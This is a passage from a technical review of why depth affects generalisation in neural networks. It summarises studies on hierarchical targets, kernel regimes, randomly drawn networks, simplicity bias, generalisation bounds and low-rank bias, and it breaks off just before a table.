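Experiments on artificial data can show what gradient descent does with a target that has many stages. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model for this purpose. Each class can be represented by several combinations of high-level features, each of those features by several combinations of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. For example, a face in a picture consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these can look different without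 changing what it is. Combinations that stand for the same feature are called synonyms. The model draws the rules for these combinations at random and then keeps them fixed, and no combination stands for two features.

If each feature has m synonyms and there are H levels, deep networks trained by stochastic gradient descent need about m^H examples per class. The table gives the numbers for eight classes, eight features at each level, eight synonyms per feature and combinations of two.

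| Levels | Inputs | Examples needed by deep networks | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

Networks with one hidden layer had to train on a sizeable share of all possible inputs just to bring their error below 70% of that of random guessing, while the deep networks had to meet a stricter threshold of 10%. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this for shallow networks only on hierarchies with two levels, so the comparison for three and four levels is an extrapolation.

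This is some of the clearest evidence that deep networks can overfit less than shallow ones. All the networks were wide enough to fit the training data perfectly, and making them wider did not improve test accuracy, so a shortage of units or weights cannot explain the shallow networks' poor results. The restrictions of convolution cannot explain the deep networks' success either, because fully connected networks with more layers than the hierarchy had levels gave similar results.

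Deep networks succeed here by learning to treat synonyms alike. Replacing each combination with the feature it stands for reduces 16 inputs to eight, then four, then two. The network can detect which combinations are synonyms because synonyms are equally common within any given class. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the networks needed about as many examples to begin treating synonyms alike as they did to learn the task.

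Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, turned this explanation into a proof for deep convolutional networks. They train one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer learns to predict the class from a single combination of features. It predicts poorly, but its output is nearly the same for synonyms, so the next layer can treat them as one feature.

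The number of examples needed depends on how much the combinations differ. At the lowest level, the class probabilities of two combinations that are not synonyms differ by about m^(−H/2). Random error in estimating a probability shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the difference takes on the order of m^H examples. The proof assumes that the designer knows how many features form a combination and that the rules do not happen to hide these differences. Ren and colleagues proved only that deep networks succeed. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

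The advantage of depth extends to continuous features. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) studied targets with normally distributed inputs in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*. In their main example, the target reduces n₁ inputs to √n₁ weighted sums, applies a cubic polynomial to each and adds up the results. It then passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The table shows what different methods should learn and how many examples they need. The numbers of examples are for 1,000 inputs and leave out constants.

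| Method | About 32,000 examples (n₁^1.5) | 1 million examples (n₁²) | 1 billion examples (n₁³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Nothing | Quadratic part | Cubic part |
| One hidden layer | Cubic approximation in the weighted sums | No further gain | Next term of the approximation |
| Two hidden layers | Whole function | Whole function | Whole function |

Here, a kernel method means learning with fixed features. A network with one hidden layer can learn the weighted sums, which reduces the problem from 1,000 dimensions to about 32. A second hidden layer can then learn the single number that goes into the curve, leaving a function of one variable.

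Dandi and colleagues proved the result for networks with two hidden layers, trained layer by layer with some special steps, under assumptions about the target and the units. They derived the limits for one hidden layer informally. In their simulations, ordinary training of all layers at once showed a similar pattern. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) extends the theory to much deeper targets and proves that residual networks trained layer by layer can learn a broad class of hierarchical models. Earlier proofs covered only targets whose number of stages grows logarithmically with their size.

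### Deep targets that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent cannot learn some targets that deep networks can represent efficiently. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, showed this with the Cantor set. The set is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Points that remain after a certain number of rounds get one label, and points in the gaps get the other. A deep network needs few units because it can fold the pieces on top of one another, one round at a time, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many.

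Whether a deep network can learn this target depends on where the examples lie. If all the examples from the gaps come from the last round, only the finest details distinguish the two labels, and a shallow network of reasonable size does hardly better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in this case, with enough rounds, gradient descent on a deep network almost certainly fails too.

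This happens because the remaining pieces are tiny. After 20 rounds, their total length is about 0.0003, so the points where randomly initialised ReLU units switch on almost certainly all lie outside them. The network's output is then a straight line across each piece. Each piece contains examples with both labels, arranged symmetrically, so their effects on the gradient cancel and training has no direction in which to improve.

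If many of the gap examples come from early rounds, a shallow network can get much of the task right, and a deep network can learn the rest. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional version with five rounds. When the examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough depth-5 network had almost no error. As the examples shifted towards the finest gaps, the best depth-5 network's accuracy fell sharply.

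Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient descent fails to train deep networks on targets where shallow networks do no better than chance. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) later proved a result of this kind, that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function efficiently only if a shallow network can approximate it at least weakly. The random hierarchy model appears to meet this condition, since a single combination of low-level features already weakly predicts the class. The condition also narrows the targets for which depth can help in practice, making them more likely to be ones on which shallow networks do fairly well and deep ones do better. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz say this pattern is common in real data.

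### Very wide networks whose weights barely move

Depth can also lose its advantage because of how the network trains. In an extremely wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, each weight hardly changes during training. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime. The network then behaves like a kernel method, predicting the label of a new input from the training examples with a similarity measure fixed by the architecture and the random starting weights. The layers do not learn new features, so they cannot learn the stages of a target.

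Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that depth makes almost no difference to the functions that fully connected ReLU networks can approximate in the kernel regime. They considered inputs of length 1 and divided functions into waves of different frequencies. The kernel has an eigenvalue for each frequency, and the smaller it is, the harder waves of that frequency are to learn. When all layers train, the eigenvalue for frequency k falls in proportion to k^(−n₁) at every depth, and only the constant in front changes. The only exception is the simplest network with one hidden layer, which misses half of the high frequencies, but a small modification corrects this.

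Their experiments are consistent with this. They applied the kernels to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, using 50,000 training images from each.

| Hidden layers | MNIST test accuracy | Fashion-MNIST test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.49% | 90.65% |
| 2 | 98.53% | 90.62% |
| 3 | 98.49% | 90.55% |
| 4 | 98.46% | 90.50% |

The equivalence does not extend to threshold units. When only the output weights are trained, the eigenvalues of a threshold network's kernel fall in proportion to k^(−n₁) with one hidden layer and k^(−n₁ + ½) with two, and the exponent approaches −n₁ + 1 as depth grows. Deeper threshold networks can therefore approximate rougher functions in this regime, which is hard to reconcile with Baldi and Vershynin's suggestion that depth makes functions smoother. Bietti and Bach also leave open whether depth helps convolutional networks in the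 kernel regime.

On hierarchical data, however, even a well-chosen architecture did not make up for the lack of feature learning. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks whose layers matched the hierarchy exactly on the random hierarchy model, but in the lazy regime the number of examples needed again grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

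## Networks drawn at random instead of trained

Architecture and training both shape a trained network, so a low test error could be due to either. Researchers can take gradient descent out of the comparison with a procedure called "guess and check". They choose an architecture and a distribution for its weights, draw every weight at random from that distribution, and check whether the network labels all the training examples correctly. If it does not, they discard it and draw again. They then measure the test error of the networks that passed.

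Guess and check selects networks only for their fit to the training data. If the selected networks predict well, good solutions must make up most of the weight space that fits the data. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, and Wilson's argument that almost any search would find good fits is a version of it.

Drawing networks at random until one fits the training data is extremely slow. If a network's labels were random coin tosses, it would fit n yes/no labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it would take about 65,000 draws to fit 16 examples and about 10¹⁵ to fit 50. Real architectures can fit the labels more often than this, but experiments still use at most a few dozen examples, or slightly over a hundred on easy tasks.

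### From the chance of fitting to a limit on error

The probability that a random network fits the data also limits its test error. Suppose this probability is at least p for every training set of n examples, and call a network bad if its test error is more than ε.

1. A bad network labels a fresh example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits n independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
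2. Averaged over training sets, networks that are bad and still fit make up at most e^(−εn) of all draws.
3. Networks that fit make up at least p of all draws, so on average at most e^(−εn)/p of the fitting networks are bad.

This share falls to δ when

**ε = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/n**

and the average test error of a fitting network is at most (ln(1/p) + 1)/n. For example, if one random network in 10²⁰ fits and there are 1,000 training examples, the average error is at most 4.7%. The number of weights and the depth do not appear in the formula. They matter only through p.

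Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a bound of this kind and explain it slightly differently. Guess and check examines about 1/p networks before one fits, so in effect it chooses from a list of that length, fixed before seeing the data. If the list is short, it is unlikely to contain a bad network that fits by luck. For p they use the probability that a random network computes exactly the target function, since such a network fits every training set.

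Like the earlier bound based on a prior probability for each function, this guarantee is useless for a large network if all its functions are equally likely. It is useful only if random weights produce the target function far more often than most others.

### The bias towards simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that random weights favour simple functions. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, and simple functions have the most settings. For ReLU networks with binary inputs, the upper limit on the probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, whichever weight distribution they used. They measured complexity by compressing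 the list of the function's outputs. If a function always outputs 0, for instance, the list compresses to almost nothing.

Changing the weight distribution of ReLU networks barely alters this bias, so it is hard to tell from them whether the bias is the reason for good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). In tanh networks, the bias weakens as the random weights get larger. Their networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer. Seven inputs give 128 input patterns and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions.

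When the standard deviation of the random weights was set to 1, a function's probability roughly halved with each additional bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each bit, so the two effects cancelled and networks of every complexity appeared about equally often. With a setting of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but nearly all random networks were complex because there are so many more complex functions.

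Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 patterns until they fitted those patterns perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with large starting weights made far more errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance on any target.

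They also tested what a hard limit on the class of functions adds to this bias by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity, this time with 100 training patterns. For the uniform learner, the error grew steadily as they raised the limit, as classical theory predicts. For the strongly biased network, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because the network rarely reached the complex solutions. Setting the limit below the target's complexity usually made it impossible to fit the training data. In this system, then, a hard limit added little to a strong bias towards simple functions. That weakens the case for structural regularisation as an explanation, at least for networks with such a bias.

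The effect of depth on the bias depends on the type of unit. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random networks with two inputs, without requiring them to fit any data. They evaluated each network on a grid of points to get a greyscale picture of its function, then split the picture into waves. They counted a function as complex if it was made mostly of high-frequency waves.

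| Random network | Effect of adding layers on complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Almost none |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian units | Sharp rise |
| Any of these units, with residual connections | Stays among the lowest levels |
| ReLU units whose outputs are multiplied by those of other units | Rise |

Width had no effect. Residual connections keep complexity low because they carry signals past units that would otherwise bend the function further at every layer. The ReLU result agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the number of linear pieces in a typical random network depends on the number of units, not the number of layers.

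These results do not support Baldi and Vershynin's suggestion that deep networks compute smoother functions. Random ReLU networks become no smoother with depth. A tanh unit with very large weights outputs almost exactly −1 or 1, much like a threshold unit. Random networks of such units become rougher with depth, and Bietti and Bach's result in the kernel regime suggests that threshold networks do too.

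Mingard and colleagues found a matching effect in trained networks. They trained tanh networks with hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks fitted the training images perfectly. Test error rose with the number of layers and the size of the starting weights. The deeper networks also had more weights, but the rise with depth is what we would expect if extra layers weaken the preference for simple functions.

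Gradient descent does not create such a preference by itself. Teney and colleagues built an architecture that sums waves of all frequencies and, when its weights are random, has no bias towards any of them. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless for prediction.

### Random and trained networks on the same images

In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used small image tasks to compare networks found by guess and check with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. At similar values of a normalised training loss, the two groups had similar test accuracy. They concluded that good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of gradient descent is secondary.

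Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein re-examined this conclusion in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Their main example uses LeNet, a small convolutional network, and a training set of 16 MNIST images, eight of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted the 16 images perfectly and tested them on about 2,000 other images.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
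|---|---|
| Random draws | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights as in Chiang and colleagues | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, well-scaled starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, a range too wide for this network. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as the network labels all 16 images correctly, its training loss is close to zero, the gradients almost vanish and training stops. The boundary between the classes then stays close to some of the training images. With smaller starting weights, training continues and moves the boundary further away. The size of the weights does not affect the random networks, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by the same positive number leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

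Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent from random networks that already fitted the data, and average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Better solutions therefore existed in the same architecture, but they took up too little of the weight space for random draws to find them often.

The architecture still accounts for much of the performance. Random networks score about 33 percentage points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, compared with 46 for well-trained ones. Mingard and colleagues argue that the architecture's bias explains why large networks generalise at all, and that gradient descent may help explain why some generalise better than others. In support, they cite an earlier study in which trained and random networks reached a given function with roughly equal probability. Peleg and Hein object that the study's approximation requires infinitely wide networks.

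Peleg and Hein widened the MNIST version of LeNet from 269 parameters to 43,746. Trained networks improved as they became wider, but random ones performed about the same, and their probability of fitting the data also stayed about the same. By the guarantee above, the limit on their error therefore barely changed, despite a 160-fold increase in parameters. The extra weights did not cause random networks to overfit, and the benefit of width came from gradient descent.

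Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks improve with width. But they compared networks with equal normalised loss, and they normalised the output by dividing it by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, a product that is not comparable across widths. When Peleg and Hein normalised by the steepest slope of the network's output instead, the trend reversed. They therefore based their conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

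Peleg and Hein found that greater depth made random networks worse. They started with a narrow LeNet that had five layers of weights and repeatedly removed the largest layer.

| Layers of weights | Parameters, MNIST version | Parameters, CIFAR-10 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 198 | 350 |
| 3 | 469 | 659 |
| 4 | 2,263 | 3,993 |
| 5 | 4,753 | 6,653 |

The test accuracy of random networks fell as depth increased. The accuracy of trained networks stayed level on the easy task of telling 0 from 7 and fell on harder ones, such as telling 3 from 5. Fully connected networks and small ResNets showed similar trends. Since accuracy fell in both random and trained networks, Peleg and Hein attribute the drop to the architecture.

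The deepest network has 24 times as many parameters as the shallowest on MNIST and 19 times as many on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is not between networks of equal size. The extra weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding weights through width did not harm random networks. However, removing a layer also changes the mix of convolutional and fully connected layers and the number of values that reach the output, and any of these differences could have contributed.

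The probability of fitting the data also fell with depth, which weakens the guarantee. Peleg and Hein infer that deeper networks produce more complex functions, but the functions could instead be simpler. As they mention, random networks can tend to give every image the same label, and a network that does so can never fit a training set containing both classes. If deeper networks do this more often, they would be less likely to fit the data even if their functions were simpler.

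The training sets had at most 32 images in the main MNIST experiments and at most 24 in the CIFAR-10 ones, although the trend on the digits 0 and 7 persisted with 128 images. Peleg and Hein note that deeper networks can generalise well when there is enough data, as experiments on full datasets show, and they do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They suspect that deeper random networks would also generalise well with enough data, but guess and check is too slow to test this.

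### A case in which depth helps random networks

Depth has the opposite effect in a simpler model that Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed mathematically in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025). The task is to reconstruct a matrix (a table of numbers) from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments, the target was a five-by-five matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and the learner had 15 sums from which to recover the 25 entries. The learner represents its answer as a product of several matrices, one per layer, and draws their entries at random until the product agrees with the sums.

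With many layers the product is almost always close to rank one, so a product that agrees with the sums is close to the target. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a poor reconstruction falls at least in proportion to 1/D. As the layers become wider, however, the entries of the product behave more like independent random numbers. In the limit, the known sums carry no information about the rest of the matrix, and randomly drawn networks that fit the data do no better than networks drawn without looking at the data. Gradient descent did well at every width in the experiments with linear and tanh units.

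In the linear version of this model, networks of every depth can represent the same set of matrices, because each layer is at least as wide as the target. Extra layers only make some solutions more likely, which can still reduce overfitting. This effect is weaker than structural regularisation, because a training method that doesn't follow these probabilities could still reach a bad solution.

The benefit depends on the target, since a preference for rank one is ideal when the target has rank one but would presumably hurt if it had full rank. Unlike the width theorem, the depth theorem also assumes linear units and rescales every product to the same size. In experiments with up to ten layers, Alexander and colleagues also saw improvement with tanh and leaky ReLU units. (A leaky ReLU outputs a fraction of a negative input instead of 0.) Linear units alone therefore cannot explain the contrast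 with LeNet, but neither result establishes how depth affects random networks on ordinary data.

### Small networks inside large ones

Buzaglo and colleagues derive a guarantee for nonlinear networks from the fact that a large network can imitate a small one in very many ways. They assume that a small "teacher" network labels the data perfectly. The large network has the same depth but wider layers. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including 0.

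Suppose there are 100 inputs and two hidden layers, with 10 units per layer in the teacher and 1,000 in the large network. Ten units in each large layer can copy the teacher's units. Their weights from the inputs, or from the copies in the previous layer, must match the teacher's, and their weights from the other 990 units in that layer must be 0. The same holds for the output unit. The weights into the other units can take any value, because those units don't affect the output.

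The imitation fixes 12,021 of the large network's 1,103,001 weights and biases. If each can take four values, a random network imitates the teacher with probability p of at least 4^(−12,021), so ln(1/p) is at most about 16,700. About 167,000 examples then guarantee an average error of at most 10%. A bound based on counting all possible settings of the large network's weights would require about 15 million examples. If every unit also has an adjustable scale, setting that scale to 0 can switch off an unwanted unit, and the imitation needs only about 5,100 fixed values.

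Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of real networks on ImageNet. To match ResNet-18, which has a test error of about 30%, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. To match ResNet-50, which has an error of about 25%, it could have about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether networks this small can label the images correctly, and ordinary training might not find them if they exist.

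*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the argument to ReLU networks whose weights can take any value between two limits, and to large networks that are deeper as well as wider than the small one. An exact copy has probability zero when weights are continuous, so Madhow and Wang construct a set of approximate copies with positive volume.

1. Layers that pass their signals on unchanged extend the small network to the depth of the large one.
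2. In each large layer, a few units copy the small network. The weights between them must lie in narrow intervals around the small network's weights.
3. The remaining units receive only weak signals from the copying units and have strongly negative biases, so their output is 0.
4. All weights leading out of these inactive units are free, because they multiply zeros.

If a layer of 1,000 units receives input from another 1,000, and ten units in each copy units of the small network, then 10,000 of the million weights between the layers are restricted and the rest are free. The number of restricted weights in the whole network is roughly small width × large width × large depth. The small network's depth also matters, because the effect of a slight change in its weights can grow exponentially from layer to layer. The intervals may therefore have to shrink exponentially with its depth, which would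 multiply ln(1/p) by a factor of that depth. For some small networks, which are less sensitive to such changes, this factor nearly disappears.

The resulting limit on the error is of the order of

**small width × small depth × large width × large depth / n**

where depth counts hidden layers. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. An error here is an output that differs from the target by more than a chosen tolerance.

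The table compares the numerator with the VC dimension, which for ReLU networks can be on the order of the number of weights times the depth. The small network has three hidden layers of ten units. The figures leave out constants, logarithms and the connections to the input and output.

| Large network | Weights | Numerator of the new bound | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 1,000 | 10 million | 300,000 | 100 million |
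| 40 layers of 250 | 2.5 million | 300,000 | 100 million |
| 40 layers of 500 | 10 million | 600,000 | 400 million |
| 40 layers of 1,000 | 40 million | 1.2 million | 1.6 billion |

For the network in the first row, the new bound is about 330 times smaller than the VC dimension bound. It still grows with depth when the width is fixed, because every added layer must pass on the small network's signals, which restricts more weights. It grows with the square root of the depth when the number of weights is fixed (first and third rows), and does not change with depth when the number of units is fixed (first two rows).

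An upper bound that rises with depth does not prove that deeper networks overfit more. This bound is also far from tight. It grows with width, but Peleg and Hein found that width made no difference to random networks. The missing factors are large too. For the first network, with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithmic factor raises the numerator from 300,000 to about 8 million before the constant is included. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for such a network on a dataset of ordinary size.

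Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. A random network that fits all the labels must then memorise the wrong ones, and the bound gains a term roughly equal to the large width times the share of wrong labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, this term reaches 1 at a width of 100, even without the other factors, and the bound becomes uninformative. For narrower networks or cleaner data, the bound shows that memorising a few wrong labels need not ruin predictions elsewhere.

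Extra layers raise the bound, but they can also make a much smaller teacher possible. A teacher two units wide with 40 hidden layers can represent Telgarsky's sawtooth with 20 folds, so the bound's numerator is 32,000 for a large network with 40 layers of ten units. With one hidden layer, the teacher needs over a million units and the large network must be even wider, which gives a numerator of about 10¹². Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason deep architectures are useful, since narrow networks need depth to represent complicated targets.

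## Narrow layers and low rank in trained networks

A narrow layer limits a threshold network by reducing the number of codes that can reach later layers. In a linear network, whose units output their weighted input unchanged, it limits the rank of the whole map from inputs to outputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network amounts to a single matrix. That matrix stretches its input by different factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. If one layer has only p units, every later layer depends on just p numbers, so the rank is at most p.

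Suppose a linear network has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and one hidden layer of p units. It has 2,000p weights, but some changes to them don't affect its output. The first layer of weights can mix the p hidden values in any reversible way if the second layer undoes the mixing. Describing the mixing takes p² numbers, which leaves p(2,000 − p) free parameters.

| Hidden units (p) | Weights | Free parameters |
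|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 19,900 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 190,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A hidden layer half as wide as the input removes only a quarter of the million free parameters, while a layer of ten units removes 98%. Adding layers does not change the count if none is narrower than p. A linear network with a single output already has rank at most 1, so a narrow layer does not limit it.

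In a ReLU network, a narrow layer does not by itself prevent memorisation, because even a single ReLU unit can keep all the training examples distinct.

### Generalisation bounds for low-rank weights

Wide layers can also have weight matrices of low rank, and Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, proved bounds that use this. If all layers have the same width and all weight matrices have rank r, the number of examples needed is on the order of width × r × D², where D is the depth. A bound based on the number of parameters requires width² × D². With a width of 1,000, a depth of 10 and a rank of 20, the requirement falls from 100 million examples to 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

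Trained weight matrices usually have many small singular values instead of exact zeros. The proof therefore splits each matrix into a part with the large singular values and a remainder. The first part has low rank, so a parameter-counting argument can bound its contribution. The remainder may have full rank, but its weights are small, so a norm-based argument works. An exponent between 0 and 2 controls the balance between the two arguments, and it can be chosen separately for each layer after training.

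Ledent and colleagues tested the bounds on MNIST with fully connected networks whose three non-linear hidden layers had 300, 400, 500 or 700 units. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each non-linear one and used the strongest weight decay that still allowed 90% accuracy. As the networks widened, the generalisation gap stayed about the same. The new bounds grew, but more slowly than the older bounds they were compared with.

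The CIFAR-10 networks had three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones, and the width of the fully connected hidden layers ranged from 100 to 1,000 units. With 100 units, the test error was 27.9%. Between 100 and 300 units, the new bounds grew about as fast as a bound based on the parameter count. With moderate exponents, the new bounds then stayed fairly level up to 700 units, as the test error did, and began to rise again from 800. The new bounds improved most on the parameter-count bound for the larger networks, because these had a more pronounced low-rank structure.

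These comparisons leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the bounds are far too large to guarantee anything for big networks. In the example above, with 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap would be about 6, although the gap cannot exceed 1. The tests also varied only width. If the number of weights W is fixed and the layers are equally wide, the width falls as 1/√D, and the requirement becomes r × √W × D^1.5. A deeper network therefore gets a better guarantee only if r, the rank of its weight matrices, falls faster than D^1.5 grows.

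### Why depth favours low rank

Depth can lower the rank of the solution even when no layer is narrow. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, calculated the smallest sum of squared weights with which a fully connected linear network can represent a given matrix. If no layer is narrower than both the input and the output, this smallest sum is

**D × Σ σ^(2/D)**

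where the sum runs over the nonzero singular values σ. To stretch a direction by σ in total, it is cheapest for each of the D layers to stretch it by σ^(1/D). That takes a squared weight of σ^(2/D) in each layer. Each further direction needs its own path through all the layers, so its cost is added to the total.

The table compares a rank-1 matrix with singular values 2 and 0 to a rank-2 matrix with singular values 1 and 1.

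| Depth | Smallest sum for (2, 0) | Smallest sum for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 20 |

If both matrices fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the rank-2 matrix at depth 1 and the rank-1 matrix at any depth above 2. As depth grows, σ^(2/D) approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value, so the penalty per layer approaches the matrix's rank. The networks can represent the same matrices at every depth, so the preference for low rank is only a soft bias.

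The preference disappears when a fully connected linear network has only one output, because its matrix then has a single nonzero singular value, and the solution with the smallest singular value has the smallest weight norm at every depth. In a diagonal network, where every layer of weights except the last connects each unit to only one unit in the next layer, depth instead favours solutions that ignore some inputs completely. In a linear convolutional network with filters as wide as the input, it favours solutions that use few frequencies.

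Residual networks add up paths of different lengths, so their bias towards low rank depends on the size of the map. Dai and colleagues showed that the cost approaches that of the shortest path for very small maps and that of the longest path for very large ones. A residual network with many layers may therefore have a much weaker bias towards low rank than its depth suggests.

### Rank in non-linear networks

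*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends rank to the functions that ReLU networks compute, using two definitions. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can change when the input changes slightly. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the input can be reduced to k numbers from which the output can be computed. The bottleneck rank is never smaller than the Jacobian rank, and for many functions they are equal.

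Jacot proved that, as depth grows, the smallest sum of squared weights per layer approaches a value between the two ranks. The upper limit comes from a network whose first layers reduce the input to k numbers, whose middle layers pass those numbers on unchanged, and whose last layers compute the output. Passing on one number takes a weight of 1 in each layer, so each middle layer adds k to the sum. In a very deep network, the middle layers contribute most of the sum, so the average per layer approaches k. All the layers can be wide, because the unused weights are zero.

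Too much depth can make weight decay favour a rank that is too low. Unlike a linear map of rank 1, which can fit only special datasets, a non-linear function of rank 1 can fit any finite dataset that has no contradictory labels. It can project the examples onto a line so that no two distinct examples coincide, then map each point to the right output. In a sufficiently deep network, the solution with the smallest weights is therefore close to rank 1, even if the true function has a higher rank.

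More data makes this less likely. The outputs of a rank-1 function lie along a single path, which must pass through all the training outputs and so gets longer as the number of examples n grows. If the training outputs fill k dimensions, the path's length grows in proportion to n^(1 − 1/k), so the function must be steep somewhere. For k = 2 and 10,000 examples, the slope must be about 100, leaving out constants. With 10 layers, a slope of 100 requires a sum of squared weights of about 2.5 per layer, compared with 2 per layer for a function of the correct rank. With 100 layers, it requires only about 1.1 per layer, so the rank-1 function may have the smaller sum.

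Jacot therefore expects intermediate depths to recover the true rank, and the range of suitable depths to grow with the amount of data. In one experiment, the target had 50 inputs, 50 outputs and rank 4. A network with 13 layers of weights and 100 units per hidden layer learned it when trained with weight decay on 500 examples, and the outputs of its middle layers had a rank of about 4. Jacot never saw gradient descent settle on too low a rank, even in very deep networks, probably because it stops at one of many local minima before reaching the solution with the smallest weights.

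Shallow and deep networks learned different boundaries in a classification task with four classes arranged side by side in a plane. Three classes met at some points in networks of depth 2 but not in networks of depth 9, as one would expect if the deeper networks first reduce each input to a position on a line, where a boundary separates only two classes. The result was almost the same with and without weight decay. Depth therefore changes the solution, but simpler boundaries improve predictions only if the boundaries between the real classes are also simple in this way.

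### Low rank in random and trained networks

*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2023) reports measurements of rank before and after training. The researchers calculated how similar the last hidden layer's outputs were to one another across a set of inputs, then computed the effective rank of the resulting similarity matrix. Effective rank is a continuous measure that is low when a few singular values dominate.

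They first drew 4,096 random networks at each of several depths from 1 to 16, with layers of 32 units. Deeper networks tended to have a lower effective rank, whether the units were linear or ReLU and whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution. The networks were untrained, so this effect comes from the architecture and the weight distribution. In the linear case, it occurs because multiplying matrices can never increase the rank, and multiplying random ones tends to make the product's singular values more unequal.

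After training, the deeper networks still had a lower effective rank, although networks of all the depths tested reached zero training error. In one of these tests, networks with 4 or 8 layers predicted new data better than those with 1, 2 or 16. This is direct evidence that some depth can reduce overfitting and that more depth can undo the benefit, although the targets were artificial.

To test whether gradient descent was responsible, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks with several other methods, including an evolutionary algorithm. They also tried random search, which kept the best of 100,000 random networks but did not fit the data perfectly. The effective rank depended on the method, but it fell with depth for every method. In another test, they started shallow networks from the same low-rank distribution of weights as a 32-layer network. The shallow networks still ended with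 a higher effective rank than the deep ones, so the starting weights cannot fully explain the difference.

The architecture thus makes low-rank solutions more common, and weight decay can strengthen this bias by penalising them less than higher-rank solutions. Gradient descent can have a similar effect without explicit weight decay, because with some common classification losses it tends towards solutions with small weights. But Jacot's experiments suggest that gradient descent also keeps networks from becoming as low-rank as this bias alone would make them.

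A low rank in the last hidden layer does not mean that the whole function is simple, and Huh and colleagues do not claim that it does. Low rank also does not guarantee good predictions. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, deeper random networks did worse on images than shallower ones.

### Adding depth without adding functions

In most comparisons of depth, the deeper network can also compute more functions. Huh and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each linear part of a network with a product of several linear layers. Multiplying these layers together after training gives a network with the original architecture, so the expanded network can compute exactly the same functions as the original, although it has more weights during training.

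They applied this to a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. In the table, a higher expansion factor means that more linear layers replace each original layer.

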